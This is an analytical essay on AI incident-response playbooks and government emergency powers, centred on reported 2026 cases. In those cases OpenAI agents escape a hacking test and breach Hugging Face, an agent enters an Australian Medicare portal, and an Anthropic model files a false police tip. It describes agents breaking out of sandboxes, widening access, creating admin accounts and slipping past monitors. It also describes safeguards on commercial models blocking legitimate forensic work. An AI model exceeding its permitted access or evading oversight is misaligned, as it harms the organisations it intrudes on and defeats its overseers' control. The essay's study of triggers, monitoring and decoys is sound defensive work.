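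China can build on a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release.

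The proposal would give officials something to monitor while they can still prevent an emergency. It adds little to the response phase, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Companies would also run many of the tests themselves, and officials would get no warning if only the company knew that a model had crossed a threshold. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

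The Chinese state can probably compel a company to stop an AI system faster than most governments can, but it is less certain to hear about the problem in time. In the first weeks of Covid-19, officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who tried to warn colleagues, although China had spent years building a reporting system for infectious diseases. A local government that has invested in an AI company might also have a reason to keep quiet.

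### Emergency planning in Britain

Britain also fits AI into its general emergency arrangements. One department leads the response to each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in a crisis committee called COBR when several departments must act. The National Cyber Security Centre would deal with a cyber attack, and the AI Security Institute can test models and works with the companies that build them. The government doesn't seem to have published a playbook for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher lists a 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, on gaps in how the government handles the risk of losing control of AI.

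The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the British government its strongest power to compel. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money and energy. The need must be urgent and existing laws inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days if Parliament doesn't approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

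A faulty agent that disabled hospitals could meet the definition, and the time limits guard against misuse. But officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency. Ministers didn't use these powers even for Covid-19, for which Parliament passed a separate act. The regulations also couldn't apply to data centres abroad, where an AI system that British hospitals use may well run.

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that specific conditions would trigger automatically. These powers would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international channels, subject to courts and transparency rules. Chatham House also suggests adding AI to national risk registers to make these triggers easier to set. In Britain, a trigger that depended on the national risk assessment might miss the newest kinds of AI incident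 unless the assessment also starts to cover more distant risks.

The WannaCry ransomware attack showed the risk of leaving a national plan untested. On 12 May 2017 it disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England. The National Audit Office later found that the Department of Health had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but hadn't tested it locally, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. A private researcher stopped the spread the same day by registering a web address that the ransomware checked before it ran. He could act because he needed nobody's permission, which is a good argument for giving governments a quick way to hear from independent researchers.

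### Agreements and channels between states

Negotiating a treaty during an emergency would take too long, so Chatham House proposes "off-the-shelf" agreements that states draft beforehand and adopt when a crisis creates the will. Each draft needs a fixed core that sets out its scope, main duties and method of enforcement. It should come in separate parts, so that states can adopt the ones that fit the event, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

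Some tools wouldn't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. The government institutes that test AI models already have a network and agreements with developers, and Chatham House proposes that they host teams of experts who could help one another across borders during an incident. It suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence.

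This realistically assumes that allies would cooperate first, but an AI agent might move from one rival's networks to another's. Sending in allied experts could even look like preparation for a counterattack. Rival states need a direct line of communication with each other for such cases.

#### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,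 2026).

Important details were missing. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would staff each end and whether the text defined an incident, which might be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't name the staff or describe what would follow an alert.

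Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their contents or when talks would begin.

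The November exchange therefore produced statements of intent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working. The leaders were expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even a working channel would help only if both governments were willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

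There is also the question of whether the other side would believe the message. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other's power company, and officials there think there is a 40% chance that the attack is deliberate. The first country sends word that it was an accident. An honest government would send this message 90% of the time, and a deceitful attacker 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to

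(0.4 × 0.3)/(0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

If an attacker would send the message as often as an honest government, the probability stays at 40% and the call achieves nothing. Suppose instead that the message contains the agents' logs and a working method of stopping them, which an attacker would provide only 5% of the time. The probability falls to about 4%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the two governments should spend less time on the wording of alerts than on what evidence will accompany them. An alert might read:

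> Since 02:00 UTC, AI agents from a company in our country have entered computers in yours. Our government did not order this. The company has stopped the copies it knows of. We are sending the addresses they used, the logs, and instructions for blocking them. We will call again at 05:00.

Sending logs to a rival exposes secrets, so officials should decide before an emergency which details they may release.

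### Policies kept ready for a crisis

People in politics also use "playbook" for policy proposals that they prepare in the hope that a crisis will make them popular. These proposals can look like emergency playbooks, but they are meant to change the law in the months after a crisis rather than to stop the harm in the first hours.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of when new laws become possible. In his model, problems, proposals and political moods develop mostly independently, and a law becomes possible when the three come together, often after a disaster. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, as public attention moves on or officials conclude that they have done enough, so an expert who starts drafting after the disaster will usually be too late. Milton Friedman made the same point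 in 1982, writing that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

People who worry about AI sometimes compare the present to February 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading but most governments hadn't yet acted. A health ministry could have drafted rules for mass testing that month without much pressure, but by April it was writing them while hospitals filled up. On this argument, anyone who expects an AI crisis should write a bill now, find a legislator to sponsor it, and settle the technical definitions, because there will be no time to do so later.

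Chatham House gives an example from environmental policy. The United States led work on an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and had a full draft years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft made agreement faster once governments were willing. But no sudden disaster made them willing, and negotiators had years to talk informally and test one another's objections. The case is therefore better evidence for preparing a good draft than for adopting one during a crisis.

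The USA PATRIOT Act shows what can go wrong. Congress passed it within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with one senator voting against it. Congress could act that quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted some of the powers for years. The government later used a section on business records to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this. Congress had given the section an expiry date but renewed it repeatedly, and the section lapsed only in 2020.

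Ready-made proposals make this kind of opportunism easier. Kingdon observed that advocates tend to attach a favourite solution to whatever problem is in the news. After an incident like the health service's, one group might call for a ban on downloadable models and another for weaker privacy rules. Neither would have prevented any of the agent's changes to records, but legislators who are frightened and short of time may not notice.

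Improvised laws have the same weakness, though. The Treasury's first bank rescue proposal in September 2008 was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury Secretary's decisions. The bill that passed two weeks later had much stronger oversight, but markets were falling in the meantime. A careful draft that critics had already read might have provided that oversight sooner.

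That depends on critics seeing the draft before the crisis. Publishing a proposal early gives opponents time to organise, which is a disadvantage for its advocate but benefits everyone else. After a crisis, legislators can also ask which parts of the proposal would have prevented or shortened it, and leave out the rest. A duty to warn organisations whose systems an AI agent has entered would pass this test after many kinds of incident. A licensing system for all advanced models might be a good idea too, but its supporters would have to show how it would have helped.

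## How prepared plans fared in the AI incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had monitoring software, staff on call and, it seems, a written AI safety incident response plan. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, used a language model to pick out serious warnings from its security data. Both companies were probably better prepared than most, so the breach is a fair test of how much ordinary preparation helps.

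### The Hugging Face breach

During a test of their hacking ability inside OpenAI, the agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face counts from 9 July because it includes the agents' route through other parties' systems.

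| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test can go on | |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident after an outage | |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in; the security team detects and stops them |
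| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data are affected | |
| 19 July | An alert leads responders to start stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Investigators connect OpenAI's agents to the breach and tell Hugging Face | Staff confirm that the stolen credentials match |
| 21 July | The company discloses its role | |
| 26 August | The company publishes its technical report | |

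#### The warnings at OpenAI

The warnings before 11 July support one reading of the breach, which IANS gives in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The responders of 27 June knew agents were passing each other messages. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. People in the company had known for about 40 days by then, but the information hadn't reached anyone who would act on it.

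The staff on call had to decide whether an odd result was bad enough to stop a test. With a written trigger, such as "agents that should be separate are communicating", they would not have had to make that decision. Following the trigger would also have meant little loss, since in the earlier example of a developer's pause, stopping was worthwhile at a 0.5% chance of serious harm.

This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Stopping the test on 27 June might also only have delayed the breach if the company had restarted the test a few days later with the same weaknesses.

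On 19 July the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents widened their access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the rule had applied that day and the page had gone out at once, responders would have paused the tests by 12:33, before the agents gained their most serious access. But the July alert came from a different kind of monitoring and might not have counted as severe enough.

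The rule is a form of pre-authorisation. It also means that responders must now justify letting a test continue, whereas in June they had to justify stopping it. The rule will probably cause many unnecessary pauses, which OpenAI will have to accept.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but generous, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. A page still would not have been enough, since the alert on 27 June did reach people.

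#### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI did not identify itself as the source through its own monitoring alone. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

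OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in touch three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a customer. If each had asked the other about suspicious addresses, they might have made the connection on 17 July, although it isn't clear when Hugging Face found the server's name. A playbook could tell responders to ask about suspicious addresses in their first call to any outside company. Asking takes a minute, and an earlier connection could have helped in this case because the agents were still active inside OpenAI on 19 July.

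For a week after the attack, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had carried it out. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. A government might have had to decide how to respond during that week, with no way to tell an accident from a hostile act.

#### What Hugging Face had prepared

Hugging Face's detection software connected scattered warnings and flagged the intrusion. The team then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. These are standard steps in a cyber playbook, and they seem to have gone well. According to the company, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test, along with some records of search queries.

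The main weakness was in getting a person's attention. The break-in began on a Saturday and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one of the fixes that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't reliably happen before. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes the debrief of a team that survived a four-day attack by an AI agent: "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." SANS doesn't name the company on that page, but the description fits Hugging Face. No single event looked severe enough to justify paging anyone, because the rules assumed a human attacker, who would take fewer and more noticeable actions.

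The investigation was partly improvised. Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, ran it on its own computers, and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

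The company's lesson is to choose and test such a model before an incident. SANS also recommends checking the model for hidden behaviour, and reports that the affected team had not done so. Without this check, a team is trusting software it doesn't know with evidence of a break-in.

An alternative is to arrange fuller access to a commercial model beforehand. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards. This may be slightly too strong, because OpenAI had a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. However, OpenAI (2026) reports adding Hugging Face to it only after the attack. The invented health service has neither spare computers nor AI specialists, so it should probably ask a forensic firm which model the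 firm uses and have the firm try that model on the logs from the last exercise.

According to the debrief, the team should also have had decoys, which are fake passwords or files that no honest user has a reason to touch, so a single use is a strong warning. SANS argues that decoys work better against agents than against careful people, and that an agent issuing thousands of commands could touch one within an hour.

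At July's rate of activity, a warning might take somewhat longer. The agents took about 163 actions an hour on average. If each action had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of touching a decoy, the chance of at least one warning would be 1 − 0.999¹⁶³, or about 15%, in the first hour and about 98% in the first day. Many of the actions took place outside Hugging Face, which would lower both figures, and an agent might learn to recognise decoys. Even so, decoys cost very little, and a warning on Saturday night would have been a large improvement.

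SANS sells training, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its broader criticism of playbooks is useful. It points out that most playbooks assume an attacker who pauses between stages, tires of failing and leaves reliable evidence. Responders who expect a pause may hold a meeting while the attack continues.

### Delays in telling outsiders

Hugging Face discovered its own intruder. Other organisations learned about theirs from an AI company, often after a long wait.

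On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company has since acknowledged the case to the Australian Parliament.

A month later, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Nobody wasted time on the tip, but only because the police spam filter happened to catch it before any detective saw it.

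| Case | Agent's action | Company found out | Outsider heard from the company | Days to find out | Days to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | Less than 1 |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |

In all three cases, the companies took longer to discover the incident than to report it. Even if OpenAI had called the Australian government on the day it became aware of the access, the government would have learned of it at least 44 days after it happened. Most legal reporting deadlines start at discovery, so they can't shorten the time before it. Companies can discover incidents sooner by searching the records of past tests, as both have now done, but it would be better to check each test as it ends.

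The delays in telling people are harder to excuse. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police that the tip was false, though the call required little more than a phone number and a copy of the form. OpenAI had reason to investigate before alarming a government, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. If Services Australia kept its logs for the typical 90 days, it would have had only six days left to save its records of 18 June when it was told.

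According to a TechRadar opinion article, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, though the companies may have heard sooner. The Philadelphia dates are more reliable because the police published them, along with the information they had received from Anthropic.

Anthropic reported that the tip and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That may be true, but a company can't always judge the impact by itself. In this case, only the police could say whether a detective had acted on the tip.

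The number of organisations to notify is also a problem. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A team that fully investigates ten cases a week would take ten weeks to reach the last victim. A notification playbook should therefore have a standard first message, an order of priority and a way to find the right person at an organisation that has never dealt with the company.

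### Decisions to stop and restart

The companies stopped tests or training several times between July and September. Each stop resembled activating a playbook, in that an event prompted it, someone ordered it and it had some condition for ending.

| What stopped | What prompted it | What came before the restart | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations, early July | An outage that agents had caused | Repairs over two days | Agents reached the internet again within about a day |
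| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, August | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of the coming Astra model | Two weeks of work on security, and smaller training runs | Training resumed; another incident followed in September |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September | An agent's limited access to the internet | Eleven days of repairs and attempts by AI agents to break out | Work resumed on 1 October |
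| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, summer | Apparently, its models' unauthorised access to three organisations | New security and alignment work | Anthropic found the false police tip in September |

The clearest case of a restart without an adequate condition followed the stop in early July. Responders took the compromised software offline, cancelled credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI's account lists these repairs but no check on whether agents could still get out by another route. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet early the next day.

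OpenAI then had trouble shutting down everything related to the model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. But they didn't stop the remaining training on the model and its derivatives until 25 July, and on 29 July they shut down a saved version they had missed. The health service's engineers made a similar mistake in their exercise, when they left one of the agent's keys off their list. A developer needs a current list of every copy of a model before it can carry out an order to stop using it.

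#### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models meant for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it wanted more evidence of alignment (that its models would act as their developers intended) before going ahead. It started the run two days later, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

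The evidence may have arrived in those two days, or it may have been nearly complete when OpenAI wrote. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company didn't publish a test that the models had to pass. "More evidence" is a reasonable goal for researchers but a poor condition for restarting, because almost any good result satisfies it.

OpenAI also did not name the person who ordered the pause or approved the restart. According to its technical report, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders and a board committee oversees them. The planned additions to its response plan would specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a return to normal. OpenAI was still clarifying this authority in late August, which suggests that staff lacked clear authority in June.

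#### The September pause

The next stop came faster, when OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Similar behaviour in June hadn't stopped even one test. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause therefore began on 20 September, which Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives as the date of the incident.

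The restart was also better. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the repaired environment, a step that was missing on 7 July. They escaped through previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before resuming.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand what result would keep the pause in place. A company that sets its condition after seeing the results can choose one it has already met. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It could meet that standard even if a harder route existed, and the agents of July had been very persistent.

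OpenAI published this account on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, so outsiders could not question the decision beforehand. The day before the account was published, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

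#### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to TechRadar, Anthropic and an evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the live internet.

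It was sensible to stop the kind of test that had failed, but the halt didn't cover the test that produced the false police tip, because that test didn't involve hacking. The model was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions forbade logging in and buying things but not filling in forms. Anthropic ended the test only after it discovered the tip on 28 September. A halt based on a feature the tests shared, such as contact with real websites, might have stopped this one four weeks earlier.

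The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), which gives legal advice to companies, recommends pre-approved shutdown controls and clear criteria for restarting. OpenAI has moved towards such controls with its 30-minute rule. Neither company seems to have published criteria from which a reader could have predicted the date of a restart.

### The parts most often missing

The technical steps were the strongest part of these responses. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face cleaned and rebuilt its systems within days. Both companies had staff who knew how to do this work once someone decided it was necessary.

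The trigger for starting a response failed most often. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June that no rule required them to escalate, Hugging Face's alerts didn't reach the right level, and the Medicare and Philadelphia cases went unnoticed for weeks. The next most common problem was the conditions for restarting, which were missing or vague in most of the stops. Notification was slow in two of the three cases with known dates. Unclear authority probably contributed at OpenAI, but there is little public evidence about who could decide what at the other companies.

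A few self-reported cases can't establish how common these gaps are. Companies are more likely to disclose an incident that went badly, because a victim or a journalist may otherwise disclose it. If good triggers quickly stopped 80 out of 100 incidents, and companies published 5% of those but half of the other 20, the public would read about 14 incidents. The trigger would have failed in ten of those 14, or 71%, compared with 20% of all incidents.

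The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI accounts for most of them, and several involve the same models and weaknesses. The company also wrote the main account of its own response, with lawyers involved and a lawsuit to follow, though the account is more credible because it includes several embarrassing details, such as the decision of 27 June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore didn't review the warnings in May and June or the response after 19 July, which matter most for judging a playbook.

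Finding that a plan lacked a part also doesn't prove that the part would have helped. The best evidence would come from incidents that companies stopped early. Without revealing any weakness in its systems, OpenAI could publish how many alerts lead to a pause under its 30-minute rule, how many of those alerts turn out to be false, and how long each pause lasts.
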